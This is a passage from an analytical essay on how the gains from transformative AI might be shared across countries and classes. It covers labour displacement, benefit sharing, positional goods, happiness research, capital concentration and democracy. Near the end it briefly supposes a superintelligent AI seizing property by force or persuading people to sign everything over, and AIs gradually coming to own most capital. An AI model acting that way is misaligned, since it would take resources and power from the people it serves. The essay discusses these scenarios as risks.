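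This loss need not last. In the example, investors could restore labour's income by adding only about 16 per cent more capital. Korinek and Stiglitz accept that investment can restore wages, but they worry about repeated rounds of automation and about shortages of land or minerals. They also expect some countries to do well, such as China, which no longer relies mainly on cheap labour.

A government can tax the people who gain from AI to compensate those who lose, if both groups live in its country. Korinek and Stiglitz point out that no institution can do this across borders, and that governments care mostly about their own citizens. They also expect knowledge to spread more slowly than it did with earlier technologies, because private companies hold much of the knowledge of how to build AI, while governments funded much of the earlier research and made it public.

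The timing is uncertain. AI in 2026 is much better at office work than at sewing, so countries that export services, such as the Philippines with its call centres, may lose customers before countries that export clothes.

### Minerals and cheap electricity

A country whose labour has lost its value might try to live off its natural resources. But natural resources provide only about 5 per cent of world income, a little under $6 trillion a year. Even if all of it went to the roughly 6.7 billion people in low- and middle-income countries, each would receive about $850 a year. In reality, a family in Bangladesh gets nothing from Chilean lithium, and much of the world's resource income belongs to rich countries such as Australia and Norway.

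If the 5 per cent share held steady, the total would grow with the world economy, and it could rise further if machines needed scarce minerals. But AI could also reduce demand for some resources. Korinek and Stiglitz warn that this could reduce oil exporters' income, but they expect exporters of rare earth metals to fare very differently.

Countries with cheap electricity could instead sell computing power. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, modelled this trade for 85 countries and found that the cost of producing computing power differs between them by only 12 to 20 per cent, because most of the cost is hardware, whose price is set on the world market. A slightly higher interest rate, or customers' doubts about whether the courts would protect their data, can cancel out the advantage of cheap power. Cheap labour could make up for bad roads and unreliable courts because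 wages differ between countries by far more than 20 per cent.

### Expertise where experts are scarce

Cheap AI might help poor countries more than rich ones, because they have so few experts. Norway has about one doctor for every 200 people, and Malawi has fewer than one for every 10,000. A fairly good AI doctor adds little for a Norwegian who can soon see a human one, but it could be the only doctor a Malawian villager ever consults. The same is true of AI teachers and engineers. Poor countries could benefit without building the systems themselves. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not* argues that developing economies can gain most by adapting cheap, specialised "small AI" to local languages and needs.

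Prices have fallen quickly enough to make this plausible. In a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025) calculated that moderate use of a leading model cost about $18 a month at the start of 2025. That was 9 per cent of monthly output per person in India and 17 per cent in Ethiopia. Of the $18, $3 was for a million input tokens. By the summer of 2026, the same number of input tokens cost 20 cents with GPT-5.6 Luna.

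According to Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report*, nearly four billion people lack the electricity, internet connection or computing they need to use AI. The report also found that people use AI less in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after accounting for income and internet access. Dennis and colleagues cite a study of sub-Saharan Africa in which 47 per cent of people in cities had internet access, compared with 12 per cent in the countryside, where doctors are usually scarcest.

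An AI doctor can diagnose malaria but cannot supply the drugs, and a villager who has lost a factory job may be unable to buy them. So free expertise could make people healthier and better educated without replacing their income. It would do more if it helped them produce more, for instance by raising harvests in a country that can no longer afford imported food. But the Kenyan trial with small business owners showed that good general advice does not always raise profits.

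### Who uses AI, and who has the computers

Microsoft estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI in each country. The table combines Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report 2026 Q1* (2026) with second-quarter figures from news reports by IT之家 (*微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%*, 2026) and the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

| Place | January to March 2026 | April to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
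| World | 17.8% | 18.8% |
| Global North | 27.5% | 28.8% |
| Global South | 15.4% | 16.2% |
| United Arab Emirates | 70.1% | 73.3% |
| South Korea | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| United States | 31.3% | 33.0% |
| Thailand | 12.4% | 13.4% |

The gap in AI use between North and South grew from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points, although both had a relative rise of about 5 per cent. Because far more people live in the South, these figures imply that the South already has about two thirds of the world's users. They do not measure how much anyone gained, since a student who asks one question counts the same as a company that relies on AI.

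Computing capacity is much more concentrated. Yam News reported in October 2026 that, according to Epoch AI, the United States had acquired 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022, and 78 per cent in the first half of 2026. China had about 18 per cent of the chips but only 10 per cent of the computing power, because it relies more on weaker chips. That leaves roughly 18 per cent of the computing power for all other countries. Per person, the United States acquired about 75 times as much as those countries. The largest AI data centres are similarly concentrated. Liang (2026) reported in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that even China had only three of the top 60 on Epoch's list.

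### Why a leading country might share

Dennis and colleagues found three motives behind calls to share AI's benefits internationally. Some people want to speed up growth and reduce poverty. Others want poorer countries to be able to develop and regulate AI, so that they don't depend on foreign systems they cannot influence. Governments of leading AI countries may also share for strategic reasons, such as winning allies and customers, persuading other states to adopt safety rules, or slowing the AI race by promising to share the benefits.

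These motives lead to different choices of recipient. A donor who wants to end poverty would start with the nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. A government that wants support for its export controls would start with countries that make chip equipment, such as Japan and the Netherlands, which are already rich. Strategic sharing may be the easiest kind to pass in a legislature, but it includes people only while their governments are useful.

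### Money, models or computing power

Money is the most flexible thing to share, because people can spend it on AI or on something they need more. Companies could give away part of their profits, or governments could put tax revenue or shares into a global fund. Dennis and colleagues note that company directors have duties to shareholders. They also note that it is unclear whether to pay foreign governments, which may misuse the money, or to pay their citizens directly, which can look like interference.

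The biggest obstacle is that rich countries already give less than they promised. Only five of 31 donor countries met the United Nations target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023. If the United States met it, it would give about $210 billion a year, or $300 for each person in extreme poverty, slightly more than GiveDirectly's long-term payments in Kenya. If American income grew tenfold, the same payments would take only 0.07 per cent of it. But countries that will not give 0.7 per cent today may have reasons other than cost, so greater wealth alone might not lead them to give more.

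Sharing access to models is cheaper and often suits the companies, which want more users. At the start of 2025, a ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month everywhere, at least a fifth of average income in the poorest countries. Companies could charge less there, as Netflix does, but customers in rich countries might disguise their location to get the lower price. Governments could pay for access, as donors do for vaccines. Access does little for people without electricity or a phone, and it also reaches people who want to use AI for cyberattacks or weapons.

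Computing power, data and training would let countries build AI systems for their own languages and diseases. Several countries could share a computing centre, as European countries share the physics laboratory CERN. But each resource is of limited use without the others. A computing centre needs engineers, and reportedly only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Leading countries also treat chips as strategic assets, and the United States restricts their export. Dennis and colleagues add that moving scarce chips away from the leading developers could delay discoveries that would also help poor countries.

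Some of this effort might be unnecessary if markets spread AI quickly on their own. Dennis and colleagues therefore recommend starting with electricity, internet connections and applications for health or farming, which carry little risk and are useful however AI develops.

### Sharing benefits and sharing power

A country can benefit from AI, for example through better diagnoses for its patients, without having power over it. It has power when it can decide how the diagnostic system works and keep using it even if the supplier objects. Cash gives a country benefits but almost no power over AI, while having its own chips, engineers and models gives it a good deal of both.

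Supervised use of a model falls near the first of these. The model stays on the developer's computers, and the hospital sends it questions over the internet. The developer can watch for misuse, refuse dangerous requests, fix faults and cut off a customer. If the developer instead hands over the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), the hospital can run it on its own machines and retrain it. Others can then copy it and remove its safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies.

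Poorer countries face risks whether AI models are handed over or only offered for supervised use. Handing over dangerous models could hurt them most, since Dennis and colleagues expect that a pandemic or cyberattack may do more harm where governments have less money to respond. Supervised use exposes them to pressure, because suppliers can withhold access. In January 2025, for example, OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in several countries, including Russia, Iran and Venezuela. A government whose clinics and tax office relied on one foreign model might have to vote as the supplier's government wished or lose access.

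A country could protect itself by using suppliers from rival countries and keeping a downloadable model in reserve. The model might be a year or two out of date, but clinics that rely on AI would stay open. Even this modest independence would require some computing capacity at home to run the model.

People do not have secure access to the gains from AI if a foreign government can switch off the service they rely on. To be included, a poor country needs enough power to make cutting it off difficult, though it does not need the ability to build the most advanced AI. This is a problem for sharing benefits now and leaving power for later, which someone who puts inclusion first might want to do.

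### Whether duties of distribution stop at the border

Philosophers disagree about whether rich countries owe the rest of the world a share of the gains or only help in an emergency. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls did not extend the difference principle to the whole world. He imagined two countries that start equally rich. One industrialises and saves, while the other prefers a more leisurely life and ends up half as wealthy. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first to help the second. In his view, rich countries must help "burdened societies" that cannot yet support decent institutions, but the duty ends once they can.

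Thomas Nagel reached a similar conclusion for a different reason in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005). He argued that a state must justify the inequalities its laws produce because it makes those laws in its citizens' name and forces them to obey. No world government exists to do the same, so Nagel concluded that people in different countries do not owe one another fair shares, though they do have a humanitarian duty to relieve extreme need.

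Charles Beitz argued in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979) that trade and investment already join countries in a single system of cooperation, so the difference principle should apply globally. He added that nobody deserves to be born in a country with oil. Thomas Pogge, in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), emphasised harm instead, arguing that rich countries help to impose rules that keep people poor, such as those that let any dictator who seizes power sell the country's oil. On this view, paying the poor is partly a way to stop wronging them.

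Both sides can defend a global minimum that covers food, basic medicine and schooling. Nagel's humanitarian duty requires much of this, and Rawls's duty of assistance supports it where a society cannot provide it alone. Beitz and Pogge would want at least as much. The two sides disagree about whether the minimum should rise with world income. If world income per person grew tenfold, it would average about $140,000 a year. A payment of $1,000 a year might satisfy Nagel if it ended extreme need, but Beitz would ask why the poorest could not have much more.

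Transformative AI could also weaken Rawls's reasons for limiting distributive justice to within a country. His example assumes that a country's wealth depends mostly on its own choices, and he thought almost any society could prosper if its people governed it well. But a well-governed country with few resources might stay poor whatever it chose if machines made its labour worthless on world markets. It might then need help indefinitely to pay its judges and nurses, so the duty of assistance would never end.

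### What people abroad supplied and what they risk

Someone who thinks a country owes fair shares only to its own people can still accept that people should pay for what they take and compensate those they endanger. Two arguments for including foreigners rest on this. One is that people everywhere wrote the text that AI companies trained their models on. The other, which Bostrom and colleagues illustrated with the example of the girl in Azerbaijan, is that everyone bears the risks of superintelligence.

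The argument that people deserve a share of the gains because AI was trained on their data is hard to apply to those who most need a share. Some of the largest known training sets hold about 15 trillion tokens, which Dennis and colleagues compare to 128 million books. That is one book for every 64 people alive, but a farmer who has never been online probably wrote none of the text. Payments proportional to contributions would go mostly to countries that publish a lot, especially in English. Korinek and Stiglitz also doubt that selling data could make up for the income developing countries stand to lose. The argument works better if the data count as a common inheritance, like mathematics, which nobody alive can claim to have produced alone.

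The argument from risk does include the farmer, but compensation for the risk of extinction gives the farmer no priority over a Swiss banker, because both would die. The farmer has a stronger claim than the banker when the risk is a smaller disaster, because an engineered disease would be more dangerous in a village with no hospital. A developer could meet part of that claim before any disaster by paying for a hospital there.

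## Whether relative position matters when everyone is well off

Even if everyone on Earth had a secure minimum that paid for good food, medicine and a comfortable home, some people might still have a million times as much as others. The owner of one of Alexander's moons might envy the owner of a galaxy. If people suffer from having less than others, the division of the gains would matter even after everyone had plenty.

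Wide gaps can harm even well-off people in several ways. They may mind having less than others. Richer people may outbid them for things nobody can make more of, such as land in a particular place. Daily life may come to depend on things most people own, so that those without them struggle to take part. Someone who feels no envy can still lose a flat to a higher bidder, or miss out on a job because employers assume everyone has a car.

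### Houses by the sea

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch argued that growth cannot give everyone what the rich have now, because some of those things are worth having only while few people have them. He called these positional goods. The term now covers both goods whose value depends on having more of them than other people do and goods whose supply cannot grow. Hirsch compared the competition for them to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees any better.

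For example, imagine a town with 1,000 families and 100 seaside houses, which cost $500,000 each and belong to the 100 richest families. Everyone's income then rises tenfold. Every family can buy ten times as much of whatever machines can produce, but the same 100 families still own the seaside houses, which now cost $5 million each.

A higher minimum would not help the other 900 families get a house by the sea. If the town paid every family an extra $100,000 a year, much of what they spent bidding for the houses would only raise the price. Equal incomes would change who lived there, since the houses would go to the families willing to give up the most for them, but 900 families would still go without. The town could do more by buying the houses and letting them by the week, which would provide 5,200 weeks a year, or about five for every family.

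The gap between rich and poor can still make matters worse. If the richest families' incomes rose a thousandfold while everyone else's rose tenfold, the richest might want large gardens as well as houses, and buy up land further inland. The other families could then end up with less space than before, despite their higher incomes.

Education is partly positional too. Hirsch pointed out that a degree helps someone get a good job partly because other applicants do not have one. If everyone gets a degree, employers can ask for a second degree. Excellent AI tutors could teach everyone more mathematics, which is valuable in itself, but they could not raise everyone's class rank.

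### The cost of taking part

In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith observed that the Greeks and Romans lived very comfortably without linen. But in most of Europe by his own day, he wrote, linen shirts had become a necessity, because everyone else wore them and a respectable day labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without one.

What counts as a necessity now changes faster. A parent without a smartphone may miss messages from a school that sends them only through an app. If courts came to assume that both sides had an AI lawyer, a tenant without one could be worse off than when nobody had one.

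The cost of taking part in society depends mostly on what ordinary people have. When a trillionaire buys a yacht, for example, other people don't need better clothes for a job interview. This is a reason to set a minimum that rises with the cost of taking part, as Anderson's threshold does, but it is little reason to limit the largest fortunes.

Reaching the local standard can also bring respect without anyone else losing it. Haushofer, Shapiro and Thomas describe Caren, a young Kenyan woman who received $1,500 from GiveDirectly. She and her husband moved from her mother-in-law's house to one with a tin roof instead of thatch, and she began to work outside the home. Her mother-in-law, who had insulted her almost daily, came to respect her more.

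### Richer people and richer countries

We can test how much people care about rank by checking whether whole countries become happier as they get richer, since growth cannot move everyone up the ranking. In 1974, the economist Richard Easterlin reported that rich Americans were happier than poor ones, but that average happiness in the United States had not clearly risen despite decades of growth. People in rich countries also did not seem happier than people in poor ones. This pattern, now known as the Easterlin paradox, is what we would expect if only rank mattered, in which case AI could make everyone vastly richer without making them happier.

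Later data mostly contradict Easterlin. As Haushofer and Salicath (2024) explain in *The Psychology of Poverty*, Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers found that people in richer countries are clearly happier, and that countries tend to become happier as their economies grow. Easterlin's own data also linked higher income to greater happiness, but covered too few countries for the link to be statistically significant.

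Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Gärling (2026), in *Economic development and emotional well-being*, used surveys of 177,948 people in 33 European countries between 2006 and 2023. Countries with twice the output per person tended to score about 0.93 points higher on life satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 10. They also scored about 0.61 points higher on emotional well-being, which was based on how often people had felt happy, enjoyed life, or felt sad or depressed in the past week. Changes within countries over time followed a similar pattern overall, but in Denmark, Norway and the United Kingdom, well-being did not rise with output. Easterlin and Kelsey O'Connor, who followed ten European countries from the early 1980s to 2018, found no significant link between growth and long-run happiness. They concluded that generous welfare programmes mattered most, which gives some support to putting a universal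 minimum first.

Researchers have also disagreed about whether individuals' happiness keeps rising with income. Daniel Kahneman and Angus Deaton reported in 2010 that Americans' day-to-day happiness stopped rising at an income of about $75,000. Matthew Killingsworth later used smartphones to ask 33,391 employed Americans how they felt, typically three times a day for several weeks. He found that average happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000, by about the same amount for each doubling of income.

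Killingsworth and Kahneman then worked with Barbara Mellers, as facilitator, to find out why their results differed. In *Income and emotional well-being* (2023), they found that happiness levelled off only among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people. Their misery eased as income rose to $100,000 but hardly at all after that, perhaps because the remaining misery was grief or depression, which money does little to relieve. Among the happiest 30 per cent, happiness rose faster above $100,000 than below it.

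But the effect of income was small. Median happiness was about five points higher on a 100-point scale at $250,000 than at $15,000, or a little over one point for each doubling. Kahneman and Deaton had found that a fourfold difference in income mattered less than a third as much as having a headache.

Killingsworth's data cannot show how much of those five points came from rank, because people who earn $250,000 have both a high income and a high rank. The European comparison suggests that rank is not the whole explanation. Countries with twice the income score about six points higher out of 100 on emotional well-being, and if only rank within a country mattered, there should be no difference between countries. However, this scale and Killingsworth's measure different things, and richer countries also tend to have better hospitals and more trust between strangers, so income alone may not cause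 the difference.

Income might still affect some feelings mainly through rank. *Income and Well-Being* (2016) reports that both absolute and relative income reduce negative emotions, but only relative income improves positive ones. Fors Connolly and colleagues, however, found that people in richer countries had more positive emotions as well as fewer negative ones.

### When the neighbours get richer

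The best-known evidence that other people's higher incomes make us less happy comes from Erzo Luttmer's "Neighbors as Negatives" (2005). Luttmer matched survey answers from thousands of Americans to average earnings in the areas where they lived. Among people with the same income, those with richer neighbours were less happy. A rise in neighbours' earnings reduced happiness about as much as an equal fall in a person's own income. Taken literally, this means that a pay rise for everyone in an area would make nobody happier. The effect was stronger for people who spent more time with their neighbours, which suggests that they were comparing themselves with them.

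Other American studies reach different conclusions. *Where the streets have no name* found that incomes in an area made no difference to people's well-being after accounting for their own income. People were much more likely to compare themselves with family, friends, colleagues and people their own age than with others in their street. *Local Neighbors as Positives, Regional Neighbors as Negatives* (2016) found that the effect of having rich neighbors depends on distance. Rich people close by may help to pay for better parks and schools, while rich people across the wider region may only push up the cost of living. Some of the harm that seems to come from envy could therefore come from competition for housing.

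People also choose where to live, which makes surveys hard to interpret. An early GiveDirectly programme in Kenya avoided this problem by picking households at random within each village and giving some of them much more than others. Johannes Haushofer, James Reisinger and Jeremy Shapiro found in "Your Gain Is My Pain" (2015) that households that received nothing became less satisfied with life the more money other people in their village received.

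The economist Berk Özler examined the study in the World Bank's *The unbearable subjectiveness of wellbeing*. He found the results credible and noted that neighbours were harmed more than recipients benefited, though most of the effects disappeared over time. In a 2019 version of the study, the harm was about half as large as the benefit. It affected only how neighbours judged their lives as a whole, and they did not report more stress or depression, or less happiness.

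Larger studies found less harm. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2019) found in *General equilibrium effects of cash transfers* that when GiveDirectly made its one-time payments of $1,000 across 653 villages, households that received nothing also gained economically. Nesterak reports in *What Happens to People and Businesses When Cash Transfers Scale?* that the researchers found no negative effects on those households. Haushofer and Salicath also describe a review combining four randomised trials, which found that cash payments had almost no effect, on average, on the well-being of people who did not get them.

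Özler suggested another reason why neighbours might have been upset. If a university hires two almost identical lecturers in the same year and promotes one three years later without explanation, the other will wonder what they did wrong. Kenyan families who saw similar families next door receive a large sum may have felt the same way. If so, the harm came from being left out for no apparent reason, and paying everyone would prevent it. The Kenyan results are then a better argument for including everyone than for giving everyone the same amount.

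### Beyond today's incomes

If happiness kept rising with income far beyond today's levels as it does in Killingsworth's data, someone with a hundredth of an equal share would be about eight points less happy than someone with an equal share. That gap is larger than the happiness gap between incomes of $15,000 and $250,000, but nobody knows whether the pattern would continue.

People may also care more about how they compare with others once they have enough. In one survey in Malawi, poor people generally did not mind the success of friends and neighbours, but some better-off people did. If that holds elsewhere, studies of poor villages will underestimate how much people would mind inequality in a world where nobody was poor.

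Enormous gaps in wealth already exist. A person with $100 billion has a million times as much as one with $100,000, yet most people compare themselves with a colleague or a cousin. A millionfold gap between strangers might therefore bother people less than a 20 per cent gap between friends.

Trammell and Patel argued in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that once machines can fully replace workers, almost everything will eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition and saved the most, unless governments tax capital heavily worldwide. Ben Thompson replied in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* (2026) that if AI could do every job, everyone could have every material thing they wanted, so it might not matter who owned the robots. He concluded that Trammell and Patel's real fear was that people would be unhappy because others had more.

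Thompson agreed that people compare themselves with others. Thompson grew up in a small town in Wisconsin and first flew at about ten, which was a source of wonder and even some status, since many friends had never flown. Today, anyone with a phone can watch strangers on private jets. Technology has made people much richer but has also given them many more people to compare themselves with. In a footnote, Thompson suggested that settling other galaxies would help, because the rich would be out of sight.

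But Thompson thought that people who care enough about others to envy them will also want other people's company, art and affection. Nobody will impress a lover with perfect goods that robots make for everyone, so people could keep earning money by providing what only a human can. Thompson objected to using envy to justify controls on capital while ignoring these other desires.

Human attention would be an unusually fair scarce good, because everyone has 24 hours of it a day, while many people own no land. If the owners of machines wanted human teachers, musicians and nurses, they would have to pay people who might own nothing else. Earnings could still be very unequal, since one podcaster can reach millions of listeners and most reach hardly any. People who could not pay as much as the owners might also have to make do with machines.

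The seaside houses are also a problem for Thompson's first point. AI cannot give everyone everything they want if some of it is scarce, so the 900 families would have reason to care about how wealth is divided even if they never looked at anyone else's photographs.

### Fair and unfair gaps

In "Why People Prefer Unequal Societies" (2017), the psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom argued that people who seem to object to inequality are mostly objecting to unfairness. They described an experiment in which children aged six to eight shared out erasers between two boys who had cleaned their room. When one eraser was left over, the children usually wanted to throw it away rather than give one boy more. But if they heard that one boy had done more work, they gave him the extra eraser.

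Adults are similar in some ways. According to Haushofer and Salicath, Emily Breza, Supreet Kaur and Yogita Shamdasani found that unequal pay damaged morale when employees could not easily see who was performing better. Silicon Canals reports that Shigehiro Oishi, Selin Kesebir and Ed Diener (2011) found Americans were happier in years when incomes were more equal. Trust and a sense of fairness seemed to explain the link, but a correlation over 37 years cannot rule out other causes.

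People who accept some inequality may still reject a great deal of it. When Michael Norton and Dan Ariely asked Americans in 2011 to describe an ideal distribution of wealth, respondents gave the richest fifth about three times as much as the poorest fifth. The richest fifth actually held about 84 per cent of all wealth, and the poorest fifth almost nothing.

Transformative AI could also make large fortunes seem less fair. Many people think that someone who builds a useful company deserves to be rich, but fewer might say the same of someone whose grandmother happened to buy the right shares in 2026. Starmans and colleagues noted that people accept unequal results from an impartial lottery, but inheritance, though also a matter of luck, doesn't give everyone a chance to win.

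### Separate rules for scarce goods

The evidence supports a minimum that rises with the cost of taking part in society. It gives weaker support for narrowing the gap between rich and poor to prevent envy, because the studies of neighbours have conflicting results, and some of the harm fades or comes from exclusion rather than envy. For goods that stay scarce, separate rules would usually help more than a higher minimum or more equal incomes.

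Some rules already keep wealth from deciding who gets scarce goods. The United States National Park Service awards permits for private rafting trips through the Grand Canyon by lottery, so a billionaire has no better chance than a cleaner. A city could keep its waterfront open to everyone, or tax valuable land and share the revenue equally, which would compensate people who own none. But lotteries ignore how much people want something, and if winners can't sell their permits, some can stay with people who hardly want them.

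Separate rules are also harder to rely on if scarce goods take up most of what people spend. In the earlier example of a family whose other costs fell by 90 per cent, rent rose from 40 to 87 per cent of the cost of its old way of life before the landlord raised it. If AI made almost everything else free, people would use money mainly to bid against one another for land and human attention, and what each could get would depend almost entirely on their share of the total. A society that relied on separate rules would then have to decide who gets most of the things money can still buy, which is close to deciding how to divide the gains. It would also have to stop the richest people from buying exemptions from those rules, since political power is scarce too.

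## Whether a minimum lasts when few people own the capital

People rich enough to buy exemptions from the rules on scarce goods might also be able to stop paying for everyone else's minimum. Those who argue for putting inclusion first usually assume that a minimum will continue once people have it. Critics reply that how the gains are divided determines who holds power, and that those who hold power decide whether the payments continue. If the critics are right, a society that guarantees a minimum now and postpones the question of division could lose the minimum and also its chance to settle the division.

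### How the gap could keep growing

In *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the economist Thomas Piketty argued that without strong redistribution, inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next until something like a war or a spendthrift heir interrupts it. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), Trammell and Patel argued that Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about a world of full automation.

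In the past, accumulating capital raised wages and lowered the return on capital, because machines needed people to run them. Trammell and Patel compare capital owners to people who own the oases in a desert. An owner who digs another well earns more, but if all the owners keep digging until the desert is a swamp, water becomes so cheap that they earn less in total than before, and everyone else benefits. Machines that need no workers would end this process, because they would stay useful however many there were, and nearly all income would go to their owners.

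Wealth is already far more concentrated than income. About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the American Gini coefficient for income before redistribution would rise from 0.42 to about 0.75, the same as for wealth. But people own different mixes of assets. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans, and a cheap house in Kansas City does not help produce computers or robots. The richest 1 per cent of households hold 54 per cent of the public shares that Americans own, while the poorer half hold 1 per cent.

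Trammell and Patel suggest that the Gini coefficient for income might settle at around 0.95 if everyone then saved the same proportion of their income and earned the same return. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But they expect inequality to keep growing, because rich people save more and can earn higher returns. Large investors can pay for better advice and buy into private companies, whose share of American corporate capital has risen from 8 per cent in 2000 to 19 per cent now.

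Suppose one family has $100,000, another has $10 million, and neither can earn a wage. The first earns a 10 per cent return each year and spends half of it, so its wealth grows by 5 per cent. The second earns 12 per cent and spends a tenth of it, so its wealth grows by 10.8 per cent. Over 50 years, the second family goes from having 100 times as much wealth as the first to having about 1,470 times as much.

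Several things that used to break up fortunes might also stop. New companies have often made people rich who started with little, but under full automation AI systems would found the companies, and investors would own those systems. Heirs could still waste their money, though Trammell and Patel expect more families to prevent this with trusts that limit what each generation can spend. Anyone who spent everything could never earn it back by working.

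The gap can grow without excluding poorer families. In the example, the poorer family's wealth grows more than elevenfold, and its yearly spending rises from $5,000 to about $57,000. But a family that starts with nothing still has nothing after 50 years. A universal minimum would keep that family from being excluded, as long as the richest families could not abolish it.

### What a democracy could do about it

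Trammell and Patel think that as long as democracy lasts, full automation should make redistribution easier. Governments would no longer need to let people keep high incomes as an incentive to work hard or start companies. Voters also tend to see income from inherited capital as less deserved than pay. Their main proposal is a high, progressive global tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. They concede this would slow growth.

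They want to spread ownership of capital as well as the income from it. If only income mattered, they argue, the state might as well own everything and share out the proceeds. The main reason to have private property under full automation would be to keep power spread among many people.

The economist Brian Albrecht replied in Economic Forces that a capital tax would hurt workers as long as their labour still mattered. Investors who insist on a certain return will build fewer machines if a government taxes them, and workers with fewer machines earn less. An international agreement would stop investors from moving their money abroad, but they could still spend it instead of investing it.

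An earlier example shows how much this could hurt workers. With an elasticity of substitution of 2 and chips that lose 30 per cent of their value a year, investors who want a 5 per cent return stop at 6.25 units of capital, and the wage is 0.875. Suppose every country then taxes their returns, after depreciation, at 20 per cent. Investments must now earn 6.25 per cent before tax, so investors stop at about 4.9 units and the wage falls to 0.806. Each worker loses 0.069 in wages, but the tax raises only 0.062 per worker, so workers would be slightly worse off even if they received all the revenue.

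The result depends on investors refusing to accept a lower return, and it describes the long run, after old machines have worn out. It is also much weaker once machines can do everything, because having fewer machines would then no longer reduce workers' productivity. Albrecht therefore has a strong argument against introducing a heavy capital tax too early, but a weaker one against having it under full automation.

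In *Dos Capital*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepted that extreme inequality follows from Trammell and Patel's assumptions, but thought many of those assumptions were unstated and unlikely to hold. He expected that voters who kept real control over capital would redistribute a great deal before a few families owned everything. If voters lost that control, whoever gained it would decide what everyone else received.

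Mowshowitz does not object to unequal wealth in itself, and would happily accept a thousand times as much wealth and an end to ageing while other people owned galaxies, but thinks people are often right to fear inequality because it leads to power. Mowshowitz also argues that once people have no leverage, anything they receive is charity. On this view, the cost of a minimum matters less than whether its recipients could do anything about it if the payments stopped.

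### Whether anyone's property would survive

The owners might lose their capital too. *On Owning Galaxies* argues that property rights are entries in government databases, and that they last only while someone with enough force upholds them. The Spanish had better weapons than the Aztecs and took their gold. A superintelligent AI could also seize property by force, or it could obey the law and persuade people to sign everything over.

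AI systems might also become the main owners without taking anything by force. Mowshowitz points out that if the law let AIs own capital, the most successful investors would be AIs, and they would gradually end up with nearly all of it.

Scott Alexander noted in a comment on *On Owning Galaxies* that companies already train their models to follow written rules, which tell them to serve users well and obey the law. If that training works well enough for people to survive the arrival of superintelligence, he thinks governments and money might survive too, partly because nobody will have had time to replace them. Other commenters doubted that rules written for chatbots would restrain a superintelligence.

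Another reply is that AIs might want property rights for themselves. In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive Assadi argued that AIs with property would have something to lose if the legal system collapsed. Each might also fear losing its own property next if seizures became normal. Salib and Goldstein (2026) similarly proposed letting AIs make contracts and hold property, to reduce the danger that humans and AIs would each try to destroy the other first. But AIs could respect one another's property without respecting ours, just as people respect one another's property but don't treat a tree as belonging to the dog that marked it.

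If property rights fail completely, ten million shares in an AI company will protect their owner no better than ten. Dividing ownership more equally would not preserve a minimum if nobody could control AI, so making AI safe comes before both inclusion and allocation. If people do keep control of AI, it still matters who has that control.

### Why governments have looked after their people

Governments build schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argued that AI could remove this motive. If most revenue came from AI companies, a government would gain more from helping them build data centres than from teaching children to read. Many parents might still want human teachers, but the government would have no financial reason to fund schools.

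Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies provided 11.5 per cent of the average OECD member's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 75 per cent of Saudi Arabia's. If a rich country came to get as large a share of its revenue from AI companies as Saudi Arabia gets from oil, its government would depend far less on its people for money.

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended the argument beyond taxes. Governments also need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials, and those people can refuse. A president who wants to cancel an election needs thousands of others to cooperate. Automated police and soldiers might simply obey, and AI surveillance could help a government stop a protest before it starts. Kulveit and colleagues think governments' dependence on people may have protected citizens more than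 elections have. People may not notice how much they rely on this protection because they have never lived without it.

Elections could continue while this protection disappeared. Politicians might ask AI systems what laws to pass and how to write them, and voters might be unable to understand the resulting laws. Companies could also use their profits from automation to win political support for more automation.

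Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may be rich but have less and less influence, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet even basic needs. A society going through relative disempowerment could still give everyone a generous income and excellent medicine, and so pass most tests of inclusion. But its people would be losing the means to object if AI systems later outbid them for land and energy, or if the government cut their income.

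In the nineteenth century, many Western countries gave poorer men the vote, and large programmes of redistribution followed. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites extended the vote to avoid revolution, and that payments alone would not have been enough because the rich could stop them once the danger had passed.

For example, suppose the poor are strong enough to revolt only one year in ten, and a revolt would bring them an average of 3 units of income a year. If the rich pay them 10 units that year and nothing in the other nine, the payments average 1 unit a year, so the poor would do better by revolting. If the poor get the vote instead, they can set a payment of 4 units every year, even when they are too weak to revolt, which makes the promise of future payments believable.

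Aidt and Jensen, in *Workers of the world, unite!*, tested the theory that governments extend the vote when they fear revolution, using European countries between 1820 and 1938. They used revolutionary events in neighbouring countries to estimate how threatened each government would have felt, and the results were consistent with the theory. They also found some evidence that wars led governments to extend the vote, perhaps because they needed soldiers. A government with an army of robots would have less reason to fear revolution and less need for human soldiers.

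Elites can also take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson argue in *A Theory of Political Transitions* that very unequal societies are less likely to remain democratic, because democracy costs their elites more. If capital owners receive 40 per cent of output and voters tax them at 30 per cent, the owners lose 12 per cent of output. If they receive 95 per cent, the same tax costs them 28.5 per cent, so they have more than twice as much to gain from a coup.

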